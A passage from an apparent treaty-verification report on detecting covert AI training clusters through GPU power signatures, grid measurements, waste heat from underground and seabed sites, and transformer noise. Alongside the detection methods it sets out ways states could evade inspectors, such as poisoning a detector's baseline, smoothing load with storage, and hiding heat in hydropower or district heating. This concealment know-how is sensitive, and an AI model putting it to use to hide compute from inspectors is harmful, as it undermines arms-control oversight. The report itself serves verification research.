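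This program had to learn from examples of training, so it might miss training of a kind that the examples did not cover. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that learned only from the operator's declared work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training on a test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

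The detector's weak point is its reference recording of declared work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If the operator ran training during the recording, the detector could treat training as normal and raise no alarm later. Kimpson found that adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work kept the detector from catching one kind of hidden training.

Both experiments used one chip and a probe on its cable. Gargiulo and Kulp say the regulator would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. Such probes could help inspectors check what a declared data centre is doing, but not find an undeclared one.

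Even a trusted meter says little about how much computing a site has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, begin with a simple balance:

energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The meter records only total electricity use. The operator controls the overhead and the energy per operation, which depends on the chip's clock speed, its voltage and the precision of the numbers. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, for Nvidia A100 chips, an older type, a power record could in the worst case fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A schedule they actually tested hid work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity. The worst-case limit fell to 5.9% if inspectors could repeat the declared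 work under the observed conditions and other restrictions applied. A treaty that capped the total computation in a training run would therefore need these extra checks as well as a meter.

### Who can take the readings

Utilities have already recorded cycles of this kind. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews about a year of synchrophasor records from Dominion, the utility that serves Northern Virginia's data centres. Synchrophasors measure the grid many times a second against a common clock. The records showed that the computers' working cycle, at about 0.40 Hz, caused some power swings that engineers had mistaken for an instability in the grid.

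This is better evidence than a simulation that the pattern persists from the chips to the grid, but it doesn't establish that the computers were training. Kimpson and colleagues measured a spectral line at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz from the power controller of a single A100. The controllers of separate chips should not be synchronized, however, so their effect should be weak in a large cluster.

The same instruments record how a site reacts when a fault on a power line makes the voltage dip. A data centre may switch to its batteries within a fraction of a second and then to its generators, which it typically has to run for 20 to 30 minutes before returning to the grid. A supposed smelter that behaved like this would be suspicious. But the reaction varies with the owner's settings. Cheerla describes a Dominion site that dropped a fifth of its load in one dip and all of it in a shallower one. Crypto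 mines also disconnect, and account for 28 of the 32 large events that the Texas grid operator has analysed since January 2023.

North American grid companies are under pressure to watch such loads more closely for the sake of reliability, not arms control. According to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC, the continent's grid reliability body, issued an alert in May after observing sudden load drops and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds". The alert set out seven actions for grid companies and covered instrumentation. In it, NERC (2026) found that the companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads, including AI training.

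All of these instruments belong to the grid companies or their customers. A suspected state usually owns or controls its grid, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. A treaty could require access to the records or allow inspectors to install their own meters. Without either, a rival would have to take readings from a distance.

An embassy could detect a sudden loss of load on the grid from a wall socket. The generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, so losing load speeds them all up slightly and raises the frequency everywhere. On 22 July 2026, a line fault in Virginia caused data centres using about 3,800 MW to switch to backup power, and Cheerla gives the frequency as 60.092 Hz, against the normal 60. The rise would have been measurable at a socket hundreds of kilometres away. If the effect were proportional, losing the reference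 cluster would move the frequency by less than 0.004 Hz, which is hard to distinguish from everyday variation, and a smelter that tripped would change it in the same way.

The training cycle would be far fainter, because the generators' momentum smooths out rapid changes. On a grid with 600 GW of generators whose rotation stores four seconds' worth of output, a swing of 35 MW once a second would change the frequency by about 0.0001 Hz, hundreds of times less than it normally varies. Long recordings could reveal a very steady cycle, but the cycle of a real training run drifts.

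A sensor close to the site has a better chance. A strong grid connection might deliver 10,000 megavolt-amperes into a short circuit, and a 35 MW swing there would change the voltage by at most about 0.35%. A good recorder on the same part of the network could probably detect this. The rival would need to already suspect a particular site and place the recorder nearby without being caught.

Ko and Zhu describe how the signal could travel further. Groups of generators on a large grid can swing against one another at certain natural frequencies, like weights joined by springs. If the training cycle comes close to one of these frequencies, the swings can grow and spread over a wide area. In the simulations, both larger sites and spreading the load over several places made this worse. A distant sensor might then show that something was driving the oscillation, but finding the source would take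 many sensors, and the utility would have a strong reason to stop the oscillation quickly.

### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Operators may weaken the cycle just to comply with their utility's rules. Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, limits the power swings of large sites to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz and to 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz. The reference cluster's 35 MW swing corresponds to a spectral line with an amplitude of about 19 MW. If the rule refers to amplitude, the operator would have to cut that by roughly half.

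Equipment that removed half the power swing at the training frequency would barely affect detection by a meter on the supply. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated this, the detection rate fell by no more than two percentage points. Removing 90% or more of the swing reduced the rate to between 45 and 63% in the middle of the frequency range. Losing half the signal would matter more for detection from a distance, because the signal there is already very faint.

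Batteries or capacitors between the chips and the meter could flatten the load completely. For the reference cluster, they would need to store only about 2 kWh per cycle but would have to charge at more than 20 MW, every second, for weeks or months. This requires expensive electronics, wears out the storage and wastes some energy. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate such storage, but they expect it would hide the cycle from the meter without slowing training.

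A utility might have asked for a perfectly smooth supply, so its smoothness would not be evidence of cheating. Inspectors could put a second meter between the energy storage and the chips, where the load still varies, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either meter would have to be inside the site, and inspectors would also need to measure inside the racks if the storage were built into them.

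## Inside a mountain: the heat and power budget of an underground cluster

Two hundred metres of rock would hide a cluster's computers, transformers and chillers from cameras and protect them from most bombs. But the reference cluster's 150 MW of power would turn into heat, which would have to leave the mountain through openings that an outsider might find.

### Data centres that are already underground

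Companies have run data centres underground for years, mostly to protect them. This is expensive, and most use existing caves, mines or military shelters (Miller 2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*). Interest rose in 2026 after drone strikes on several Amazon data centres.

The best-known underground data centre is Pionen, about 30 metres below Stockholm. Sweden built it in 1943 as a civil defence bunker. The internet provider Bahnhof now runs it and uses diesel engines from German submarines for backup power. Its cooling plant can remove about 1.5 MW of heat, or 1% of what the reference cluster produces. Iron Mountain's data centre at Boyers, Pennsylvania, is perhaps ten times as large. It occupies part of a former limestone mine where the air stays at 12 to 13°C all year.

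Norway has larger sites because its fjords supply cold water all year. Green Mountain has about 25 MW of capacity in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger. The owners of Lefdal, a former olivine mine further north, advertise room for more than 200 MW, though the computers there probably need only a fraction of that so far. Both sites pass their heat to fjord water. The Chinese internet company Tencent dug its Qixing data centre into a hill in Guizhou province and cools it largely with outside air. Tencent says the site can hold 300,000 servers, which would draw around 100 MW at 300 to 400 watts each.

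Engineers could therefore probably build the reference cluster underground. None of these sites is a test of secrecy, because their owners advertise them.

### What rock and groundwater can absorb

The steady cool air at Boyers might suggest that a mine cools its computers for nothing. Rock does absorb heat, but slowly, and less and less as it warms. If a tunnel wall passes heat into the rock at a constant rate of q watts per square metre, its temperature rises by

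ΔT = (2q / k) × √(αt / π)

where t is the time, k is the rock's conductivity (how readily heat flows through it) and α its diffusivity (how fast a change in temperature spreads). Typical values for hard rock are 3 W/mK and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s. If the designers let the wall warm by 20 K over one year, q comes to about 8 watts per square metre, and 150 MW needs some 18 square kilometres of wall. In tunnels ten metres across, that is 580 km of tunnel and 45 million cubic metres of rock to dig out. A round tunnel absorbs up to half as much again as a flat wall, because the heat spreads outwards, but parallel tunnels soon warm one another's rock.

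A longer programme needs even more wall area, because the rate at which rock absorbs heat falls with the square root of time. Four years would need 36 square kilometres. Four days, long enough to repeat GPT-4's training, would need just under 2 square kilometres, or 60 km of tunnel. Water stores heat better than rock. A flooded mine holding 10 million cubic metres could absorb the cluster's whole output for 65 days while warming by 20 K. A short training run beside such a mine might release very little heat while it lasted, and the mine would cool slowly afterwards.

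Groundwater can also carry heat away. Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues (2016), in *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled*, studied whether a small secret reactor could use it. One well would draw cold water and another would return it hot, further along the direction in which the groundwater flows. To stop the hot water from drifting back to the first well, the two have to be at least this far apart:

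L = 2V / (πbKI)

Here V is the flow of water, b the thickness of the water-bearing layer, K how easily water moves through it and I the slope that drives the flow. A 30 MW reactor that heats its water by 70°C would need 8,900 cubic metres a day, which one well half a metre wide could supply. In typical ground the wells would have to be 6.5 km apart. There would be no steam or warm river, and an outsider might see only the wellheads.

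An AI cluster is a harder case because its chips need cool water, which might leave them at 45°C instead of the reactor's 90°C. If the groundwater started at 20°C, the reference cluster would need 124,000 cubic metres a day, or 14 such wells, and at least as many to return the water. The formula gives a distance of about 90 km, but it assumes the site runs indefinitely. The ground stores heat, and a year's output would warm a 50-metre layer by 25 K over only 1.6 square kilometres, so wells a little over a kilometre apart could probably run for a year before the warm water came back. They would need very permeable gravel or limestone, which Kim and colleagues describe as difficult to build on, whereas tunnellers prefer solid rock.

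Thermal cameras are unlikely to see heat stored deep underground. To warm the surface by no more than 0.2°C, a 90°C source has to lie more than 100 metres down, assuming the surface loses 10 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. The cluster's 45°C water would need about 50 metres. A hall under 200 metres of rock would warm the ground above it by less than 0.05°C, and the heat would take centuries to arrive. In a supplement, Kim and colleagues estimate that three or four metres of limestone over a 90°C source would keep the surface within 0.2°C of the air on a clear night, which they take as the limit of detection. That depth is too small because bare ground on such a night is normally colder than the air, so a patch as warm as the air would stand out.

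Radar might detect stored heat that a thermal camera misses, because warm ground expands. Space War's *Satellite imagery detects thermal uplift signal of underground nuclear tests* reports that researchers used satellite radar to measure a rise of less than two inches in the ground at Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. The rise began four years after underground explosions, when a plume of warm groundwater reached the surface. One of the researchers cautioned that the method would not work everywhere. Warming a 50-metre layer by 25 K would thicken it by one or two centimetres, which radar satellites can measure, but pumping groundwater for irrigation can move the land by as much.

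### Water, air or steam

A cluster that runs for years has to send its heat out of the mountain, and the openings it needs depend on what carries the heat:

| Way out | What has to flow | Opening | What shows outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| River water, warmed by 10 K | 3.6 m³ a second | A pipe 1.5 m across | Warm plume, open water in winter |
| Dry air, warmed by 15 K | 8,300 m³ a second | 830 m² of shaft, and the same for intake | Shafts, fans, warm air |
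| Evaporation | 5,300 tonnes of water a day and 3,300 m³ of air a second | 330 m² of shaft, and the same for intake | Vapour plume |
| Groundwater, warmed by 25 K | 1.4 m³ a second | 14 wells, and at least 14 to return the water | Wellheads, slight rise of the ground |

Cooling with dry air is the most conspicuous option. At 10 metres a second, the exhaust alone needs four shafts 16 metres across, which together carry about 8,000 cubic metres of air a second. A large mine might use 1,000, so an analyst who could estimate the size of the shafts would not mistake them for an ordinary mine's. The warm openings would cover about two-fifths of the area of the coolers in the earlier 10 MW thermal-imaging example.

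Evaporation needs only about two-fifths as much air, because most of the heat leaves as water vapour. A single well of the kind Kim and colleagues describe could supply the little water it needs. But the moist air turns to fog in cold weather. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a November 1945 letter from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, to Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police. Kurchatov warned that steam from cooling towers would reveal the planned plutonium plant, above all in winter, and wanted to move the plant beside a lake. Others objected that pilots could navigate by the lake. Kurchatov answered that the area was full of lakes of a similar shape, and the Soviet government built the plant there. A Landsat image later showed a plume of warm water in the lake.

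Observers can also estimate a site's waste heat from its cooling towers. In the CIA's *Somewhere in Siberia*, analysts who had heard about a Soviet film of a reactor reasoned that the reactor would need three working towers, each removing about 200 MW of heat. From this they calculated that the station turned 15% of its heat into electricity, not 22%. One such tower would be enough for the reference cluster.

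A city could take the heat instead. Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025) mentions a data centre in the bedrock under Helsinki whose waste heat warms thousands of homes. In winter 150 MW would heat roughly 100,000 flats, and the heat would escape through their walls and windows without a plume. In summer the flats would need heat only for hot water, so the cluster would need a much larger city or a second way to shed heat. The heating company would also have to know about the cluster.

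### The reactors under the Yenisei's bank

The Soviet Union, and later Russia, ran a far hotter plant inside a mountain for more than 50 years. In 1950 Stalin approved the plant, a plutonium factory code-named Krasnoyarsk-26, on the east bank of the Yenisei in Siberia, about 50 km from Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government chose the mountain to protect the plant from air raids. More than 65,000 prisoners and 100,000 soldiers dug some 3,500 rooms, 200 to 250 metres underground, and workers reached them by train through a 5 km tunnel.

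Three reactors started there in 1958, 1961 and 1964, and the last ran until 2010. Their power was secret, but outsiders estimated that each produced about 2,000 MW of heat after upgrades. Together they would have given off 40 times as much heat as the reference cluster. The ventilation changed the air only once every ten hours, so it cannot have removed much of this heat. Most of it went into the Yenisei River, whose water was pumped straight through the first two reactors and back out. The third had a closed circuit, supplied the nearby town with electricity and heat, and passed its remaining heat to the river through a second loop.

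The Yenisei carries about 3,000 cubic metres of water a second there. The 4,000 MW from the first two reactors would have warmed the fully mixed river by about 0.3°C. The reference cluster would warm it by 0.01°C, too little to measure against the river's daily temperature changes. The heat is easier to find near the outfall, before the water mixes. Landsat images from 1989 showed two warm streams entering the river, the upstream one from the first two reactors and the other from the third.

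The cluster's stream would be at the limit of what Landsat could detect. Its extra heat would be enough to warm 36 cubic metres of water a second by 1 K. In a current of one metre a second, that water would form a layer one metre deep and 36 metres wide. Within a 60-metre pixel, Zhang's measure of signal (area multiplied by temperature difference) would be about 2,200 m²·K, against a threshold of 2,000 to 4,000 m²·K for Landsat-7. Once the water had mixed to a depth of three metres, the signal would fall to about 700 m²·K.

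A sharper thermal camera would do better. SatVu's *Use case* describes thermal images of the North Korean nuclear centre at Yongbyon, which showed little heat on 28 October 2023 and warm water leaving the site on 23 November and 6 December. 38 North, a research group that studies North Korea, concluded that the site's larger reactor might be in testing or early operation. At full output, that reactor is usually estimated to produce around 100 MW of heat, which is a fair match for the reference cluster. An operator could weaken the plume by mixing the warm water with more cold water before releasing it. Many ordinary power stations do this to protect fish, so it would not look suspicious on its own.

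A river hides waste heat less well in winter if it freezes. At −20°C open water loses roughly 500 watts per square metre, so 150 MW of waste heat could keep about 0.3 square kilometres free of ice. That area would fill 3,000 pixels of a free Sentinel-2 image and be visible without a thermal camera. This sign would be useless on the Yenisei, where water from the dam above Krasnoyarsk already keeps a long stretch of the river open.

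A cluster inside an underground hydropower station might be the hardest for an analyst to detect. China and Norway have many of these stations, with tunnels, guarded entrances and high-voltage lines. A station that generates 1,000 MW from a 200-metre drop passes about 570 cubic metres of water a second, and the heat from a 150 MW cluster would warm that water by 0.06°C. The cluster could also draw its power straight from the generators, and the station would then deliver 15% less electricity to the grid than its water could produce. A rival might notice the shortfall if it could estimate the river's flow and see the station's output, but the suspected state would hold the output records.

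### What foreign intelligence knew about Krasnoyarsk-26

The CIA suspected an atomic site near Krasnoyarsk long before the first reactor started, according to *Mission to Birch Woods*, the recollections of CIA analyst Lowenhaupt. Declassified reports published in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) provide further evidence.

| Date | Source | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
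| Early 1951 | A defector | Trainloads of mining equipment had gone there, so he assumed a uranium mine |
| 1952 | A published Soviet directory | Every local government centre in the area had disappeared from the list |
| Before 1957 | A returned German prisoner of war | Hearsay about many kilometres of concrete-lined tunnels |
| Early 1957 | A camera balloon recovered in the Aleutian Islands | A new city and what looked like a vast mining works |
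| 1957 | Someone who had been at the site | A plant "entirely underground", with eight watchtowers |
| August 1957 | A U-2 spy plane | Nothing, because of heavy cloud |

By 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified all the Soviet centres that produced plutonium and enriched uranium, Bukharin writes. It confirmed the location of the site near Krasnoyarsk before it confirmed the site's purpose, and the early clues came mostly from people and trains. The Soviet authorities had tried hard to keep workers from talking. Soldiers who worked on nuclear construction signed 25-year secrecy agreements, and prisoners who had worked on it finished their sentences in remote northern camps. But the workforce was so large that some people got out and talked.

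The one early report of heat shows that such clues can mislead. The 1957 source described "tremendous heat" rising from a lift shaft all day, but the first reactor did not start until 1958, so the heat must have come from something else, such as machinery or steam pipes.

With tunnelling machines and a much smaller excavation, a modern builder might need hundreds of workers where Krasnoyarsk-26 needed more than 100,000, leaving far fewer possible informants. An AI cluster also lacks the kind of trace that confirmed there was a uranium enrichment plant at Tomsk, another secret atomic city in Siberia. Lowenhaupt recalls that the CIA obtained a fur hat from a man who had lived there, and laboratories found uranium on it at 50 parts per billion, slightly enriched in the type used for bombs. The water and air that leave an AI cluster carry no such material and are only warmer than before.

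### Cables, spoil and vibration

The power supply is easier to hide than the heat. At 230 kV, three buried cables can carry all the power the reference cluster needs. The trench would show in overhead images for a while, as a gas pipeline's does. The transformers could stand in a cavern, as they do in many underground hydropower stations. An analyst might then see a power line that stopped at a substation near a mountain, with nothing visible nearby to use the electricity.

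American analysts found clues of this kind at Krasnoyarsk-26. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), which uses the American name for the site, lists a main substation that took power from the Krasnoyarsk grid and sent part of it to the underground area. Two 35 kV lines also ran there from another substation, and steam pipes led from a heating plant to the service tunnels. Two such lines usually carry a few tens of megawatts, but analysts could not work out the mountain's total power use from them, because the main substation also supplied it and the third reactor generated electricity inside.

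Analysts of that period sometimes learned more by studying the whole grid. Lowenhaupt recounts in *The Decryption of a Picture* how the CIA tried in 1958 to work out the power supply of the atomic plants in the Urals, starting from a Soviet magazine photograph of the regional grid's control room. By 1965, according to Bukharin, overhead pictures and grid analysis had given reasonably accurate figures for the power entering the Soviet uranium diffusion plants. This took years of work on a few very large plants.

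The reference cluster might need 30,000 square metres of floor for its racks, chillers, pumps, transformers and passages, and with high ceilings about 300,000 cubic metres of space. Broken rock takes up about 50% more room than solid rock, so lorries would make some 30,000 trips to remove it, and a heap five metres deep would cover nine hectares. Ordinary satellite pictures would show a heap of that size. The balloon pictures of Krasnoyarsk-26 also showed the digging, but not its purpose. A rival would struggle to tell the heap from one left by a mine, a road tunnel or a hydropower scheme, all of which are common in mountains. A state that reused an old mine or military tunnel would leave no new heap at all.

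Geophysical instruments can find a cavern if they are close enough. A cavern of 300,000 cubic metres 200 metres underground weakens gravity at the surface directly above it by about one part in seven million. A portable gravimeter can measure changes of one part in a hundred million, so inspectors who carried one across the mountain might detect the cavern, unless natural variations in the rock hid it. At a satellite's height of 500 km, the effect would be about six million times weaker, far too small to measure.

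Excavating the cluster's halls with explosives would also cause small earthquakes. The work might take 900 half-tonne blasts over a year or two. Seismometers within some tens of kilometres would record them, but the suspected state usually owns those instruments. The worldwide network that monitors nuclear tests was designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tonnes, 2,000 times larger. Quarries blast just as often, and a boring machine needs no blasting. Once the site was running, its pumps and fans would vibrate steadily. A sensor on the mountain might detect this, but a distant one could not distinguish it from the vibrations of roads and factories. All these methods would help inspectors who had permission to examine a particular mountain, but a rival searching a whole country would still depend on pictures, informants and luck.

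### Could Beijing Military City shelter an AI programme?

Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, discusses a possible underground AI site in his newsletter article *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. The Financial Times had reported signs of underground construction at a military complex in south-west Beijing that covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon. Webster suggests that part or even most of the complex could serve a data centre for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

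Webster argues that the site has room to expand, that its official purpose already explains its heavy security, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. He also argues that one huge site trains AI faster than several distant ones, because data takes time to travel between them. He says there is "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" there, based on a preliminary review by a non-specialist, but adds that a government committed to a secret programme would try to conceal such evidence.

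He wrongly compares the complex's 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for the data centre that Meta plans in Louisiana. Ninety-two acres is roughly the floor area of Meta's buildings, four million square feet, while the site covers about 2,250 acres. The Beijing complex is therefore smaller than Meta's site, though still much larger than the reference cluster would need.

The lake would probably expose the cluster more than hide it. A lake loses roughly 35 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms above its usual temperature. If the whole 150 MW went into one square kilometre of water, the lake would settle about 4°C above normal. By Zhang's measure that is a signal of 4 million m²·K, a thousand times what Landsat-7 needs to detect it. At least part of the lake would also stay unfrozen in January, when Beijing's other lakes freeze, and analysts could check this in free satellite images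 from several winters.

The military buildings would be better cover, at least for part of the year. If the complex had 3 million square metres of offices and housing, which is plausible for its size, its air conditioning might remove 150 MW of heat on a hot day. Cooling towers that could serve an AI cluster would then look normal in July, but running them in January, when offices need heating, would be hard to explain. The cluster's heat could warm the offices in winter, but in April and October the buildings would need little heating or cooling. The power supply would be inconspicuous because the cluster would add about half a per cent to Beijing's peak demand, which is above 25 GW.

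Finding no evidence of a cluster makes one less likely, though Webster's remark about concealment is reasonable. If a thorough search would find a cluster there four times out of five, finding nothing would cut the odds that one exists to a fifth of what they were. A quick look by a non-specialist lowers them much less. The article therefore gives a reason to examine the site, but not to believe that a cluster is there. The hypothesis would be better if it came with an observation that could count against it, such as a frozen lake and idle cooling towers in winter.

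### A protected site and a secret one

Krasnoyarsk-26 was secret for only a few years, but the rock protected it for as long as it ran. This would matter to any state that relies on being able to stop a rival's AI project, since finding a cluster might not be enough to destroy it. An attacker who knew about a cluster under 200 metres of rock could probably not destroy the chips with ordinary bombs, but the river intake, the fans or cooling towers and the incoming power line would still be exposed. Cutting the cooling would stop the cluster quickly. If its water loop held 1,000 cubic metres, 150 MW of heat would warm the water by 20°C in about nine minutes, and the operators would have to shut down.

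The chips would survive, and the owner might replace a pump house within weeks or have a spare ready inside the mountain, so the attacker would have to strike again. An attacker could therefore threaten to interrupt work at a known underground site repeatedly. This threat is weaker than the threat to destroy an open campus, but much stronger than any the attacker could make without a known target.

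A rival cannot threaten a secret site until it finds it. To keep the site secret, the builders must hide the spoil, the workers, the power supply and the heat all at once, and keep hiding the heat for as long as the site runs. Building underground only for protection is less demanding, because the cooling towers can stand in full view. A state that began by digging openly would give its rivals a long warning, because a cavern of this size could take years to excavate. A state that already had a suitable mine, or a hydropower station with a spare hall, could skip the digging, and its breakout time would depend mainly on how fast it could move and connect the chips.

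A site's location can also be known while its contents stay secret, and the Soviet Union kept this kind of secret for longer than it hid any site inside a mountain. American intelligence knew where the uranium enrichment plant at Novouralsk was, but in July 1964 it still judged that the Soviet Union was probably not enriching much uranium with centrifuges. By the end of that year, according to Bukharin, a full industrial centrifuge plant was running at Novouralsk.

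## On the seabed: heat, sound and cable ships

Companies have put computers on the seabed to save the electricity and fresh water that cooling normally uses. A state might put them there for secrecy, since seawater would cover the computers and absorb their heat. The largest underwater data centre running today has about 1.5% of the power of the reference cluster, so the case for hiding a large one there is based on calculation.

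### Underwater data centres so far

Microsoft's Project Natick put one rack of servers in the sea off California for a few months in 2015. Microsoft says that in spring 2018 the team lowered a cylinder the size of a shipping container to the seabed off Orkney, 36 metres down, and raised it two years later. The cylinder held 864 servers and drew 240 kW. The team had filled it with dry nitrogen, which doesn't corrode metal, and fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate in a comparable data centre on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

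Only the Chinese company Highlander runs underwater data centres commercially, through its subsidiary HiCloud. It placed its first commercial module off Hainan in 2023 and plans a hundred. Xinhua's *China launches pioneering underwater intelligent computing cluster in Hainan* (2025) reports a second module with room for over 400 servers.

Its newer site is 10 km off Shanghai. Zhang Long (2026), in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*, described the 2.3 MW first phase as running in February, while China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) reports that it began operating in May. Press reports often give the site's capacity as 24 MW, but that includes a second phase on which work had not begun as of June.

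The Shanghai site is also partly above water, so it can be found in satellite pictures. Fan (2026), in *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power*, describes a steel structure that rises 32 metres above the waves beside more than 50 wind turbines. According to Caixin Global's summary of that article, the platform holds the power equipment, which makes maintenance much cheaper, and a submerged cabin of 1,950 tonnes holds the servers.

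Matching the reference cluster's 150 MW would take 65 such cabins or 625 Natick cylinders. If the Shanghai cabin held chips as efficient as the H100, it would have about 1,500 H100e, but HiCloud has not disclosed which chips it uses.

### How much a cluster would warm the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, which Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser published in September 2026, examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They assume 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, standing 15 to 30 metres apart. The cluster would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares, equivalent to a square 130 to 300 metres on each side.

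A current carries the heat away. If it spreads the heat evenly through a band of water w metres wide and d metres deep, the water warms by

ΔT = P / (C × v × w × d)

where P is the waste heat, v the speed of the current and C the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, about 4 million joules. Natick offers a check. A current of half a metre a second past a cylinder 12.2 metres long and 2.8 metres across would warm by about 0.0035°C. Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* quotes Microsoft's researchers as putting the warming a few metres downstream at a few thousandths of a degree at most.

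For a large cluster, Teague and colleagues chose figures that make the heat easy to see. They took 200 MW, a width of 100 metres, which is narrower than the most compact layout, and a mixing depth of only 10 metres, as in summer, when a warm layer floats on colder water. They set the limit of concealment at 0.3°C because sea temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins. The current then has to be at least

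v = 200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) = 0.17 metres a second

Most coastal currents are faster than this, but in a lake or sheltered inlet, wind alone might move the water at 5 millimetres a second. By one calculation, 150 MW of heat, even spread over a width of 300 metres, would then warm the water by about 0.7°C if it mixed down to 35 metres, and by 2.4°C if it mixed down to only 10 metres.

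The table applies the formula to the reference cluster's 150 MW. The second and last rows are additional cases.

| Water and layout | Current (m/s) | Width (m) | Mixing depth (m) | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow coastal current, compact site | 0.17 | 100 | 10 | 0.2°C |
| Moderate tidal current, compact site | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.08°C |
| Calm water, fully mixed | 0.005 | 300 | 35 | 0.7°C |
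| Calm water, summer layer | 0.005 | 300 | 10 | 2.4°C |
| Calm water, 75 pods in a line | 0.005 | 2,250 | 35 | 0.09°C |

The current affects the warming most, because it can differ a hundredfold between sites, while the mixing depth and the width of a compact site differ only about threefold. The power varies even less. The study's upper figure of 200 MW is probably too high for this amount of computing, since newer chips need less. At the roughly 50 MW that the best chips of 2028 would need, a current of 0.04 metres a second would keep the warming below 0.3°C.

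An operator can also place the pods in a line across the current, where they would hardly warm even calm water. This advantage would disappear whenever the current ran along the line. The operator would also need optical links with a longer range than the roughly 50 metres that AI clusters normally use between racks and their nearest switches.

The 2.4°C case is doubtful for pods on a deep seabed. If a warm layer lies over cold water, heat released at 35 metres goes into the cold water first. Spread through the lower 25 metres, it would warm that water by about 1°C, and most of it would stay there if the surface layer had started 5°C warmer. The surface would warm by the full amount only if the pods stood in the upper layer, as they would at the 10-metre depth that offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts 'World's First' Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026) gives for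 Shanghai.

The turn of the tide makes a hidden seabed data centre easier to detect, because slower currents disperse its heat more slowly. A tidal current that peaks at 0.5 metres a second stays below 0.17 metres a second for about 80 minutes each time it turns, roughly four times a day. In one hour of completely still water, 150 MW of waste heat would warm the top 10 metres over one hectare by more than 1°C, or over nine hectares by 0.15°C. To detect this, a satellite would have to pass while the water was slack, and the heat would have to reach the surface in time.

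A closed bay would warm as the lake near Beijing Military City would, because the heat could leave only through the surface. The reference cluster would keep about 14 square kilometres of such a bay 0.3°C warmer than normal. A bay that looks sheltered enough to hide construction is therefore a poor place to run the cluster.

### Why a warm patch would be hard to see from orbit

Teague and colleagues cite a 2006 study that used satellites to track the plume of warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant up to 100 km from its outfall. The plant generates 5,900 MW of electricity, so at a typical efficiency of 33% it releases about 12,000 MW of heat, 80 times as much as the reference cluster. It releases this heat at one point on the surface, where the warm water floats and satellites can detect it. A cluster on the seabed would release its heat over several hectares, under tens of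 metres of water that would dilute it on the way up.

A thermal camera records only the top fraction of a millimetre of the sea. The smallest temperature difference Landsat-7 can detect with its 60-metre pixels is about 0.6 to 1.1°C, which is above the 0.3°C limit. The best instruments for measuring sea temperature have pixels around a kilometre wide. A plume 100 metres wide and 0.3°C warmer than its surroundings would fill a tenth of such a pixel and raise its average by 0.03°C.

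SatVu's HotSat-2 has 3.5-metre pixels, but it works in the mid-wave band and lacks the two long-wave channels, near 11 and 12 micrometres, needed to measure sea temperature accurately from infrared light. Water vapour absorbs light unequally in the two channels, so the difference between them shows how much the air has dimmed the signal.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an analyst looking for a cluster needs only the temperature difference from the sea a few hundred metres away, and the air above both is nearly the same. Even without such a correction, SatVu's earlier pictures of Yongbyon in North Korea showed warm water leaving the site. A sharp mid-wave camera could probably detect the calm-water cases in the table if the heat reached the surface. SatVu would have to demonstrate over water that its camera is sensitive enough to register differences of 0.1 or 0.2°C.

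The 0.3°C limit also depends on having only one image. A cluster stays in place for years, so an analyst could average many images to reduce random variation. If the sea's temperature varies by 0.4°C from one image to the next, the average of 100 independent images would be uncertain by only 0.04°C. But Bernstein found five usable Landsat images a year for his site in Ohio, and at that rate collecting 100 would take 20 years. River mouths, sandbanks and currents also leave lasting patterns in coastal water, so the analyst would still have to rule them out as the cause of a faint patch that never moved.

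### Listening for transformers

Sound travels through water much better than light or infrared. If an alternating-current cable supplied the cluster, the pods would need transformers to lower the voltage. A transformer hums because its iron core changes shape slightly twice in every cycle of the current, which gives a steady tone at 100 Hz on a 50 Hz grid and 120 Hz on a 60 Hz grid.

Teague and colleagues estimated how loud this would be from the noise limits for ordinary transformers in air. They converted these limits to underwater levels, subtracted 15 to 25 decibels for the pod's walls and added about 20 for the number of pods, which gave 127 to 147 decibels at one metre. These figures can't be compared directly with decibel levels in air, which use a different reference. A site drawing 150 MW would emit at most about four thousandths of a watt of sound.

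The level then falls with distance, by roughly

loss = 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres)

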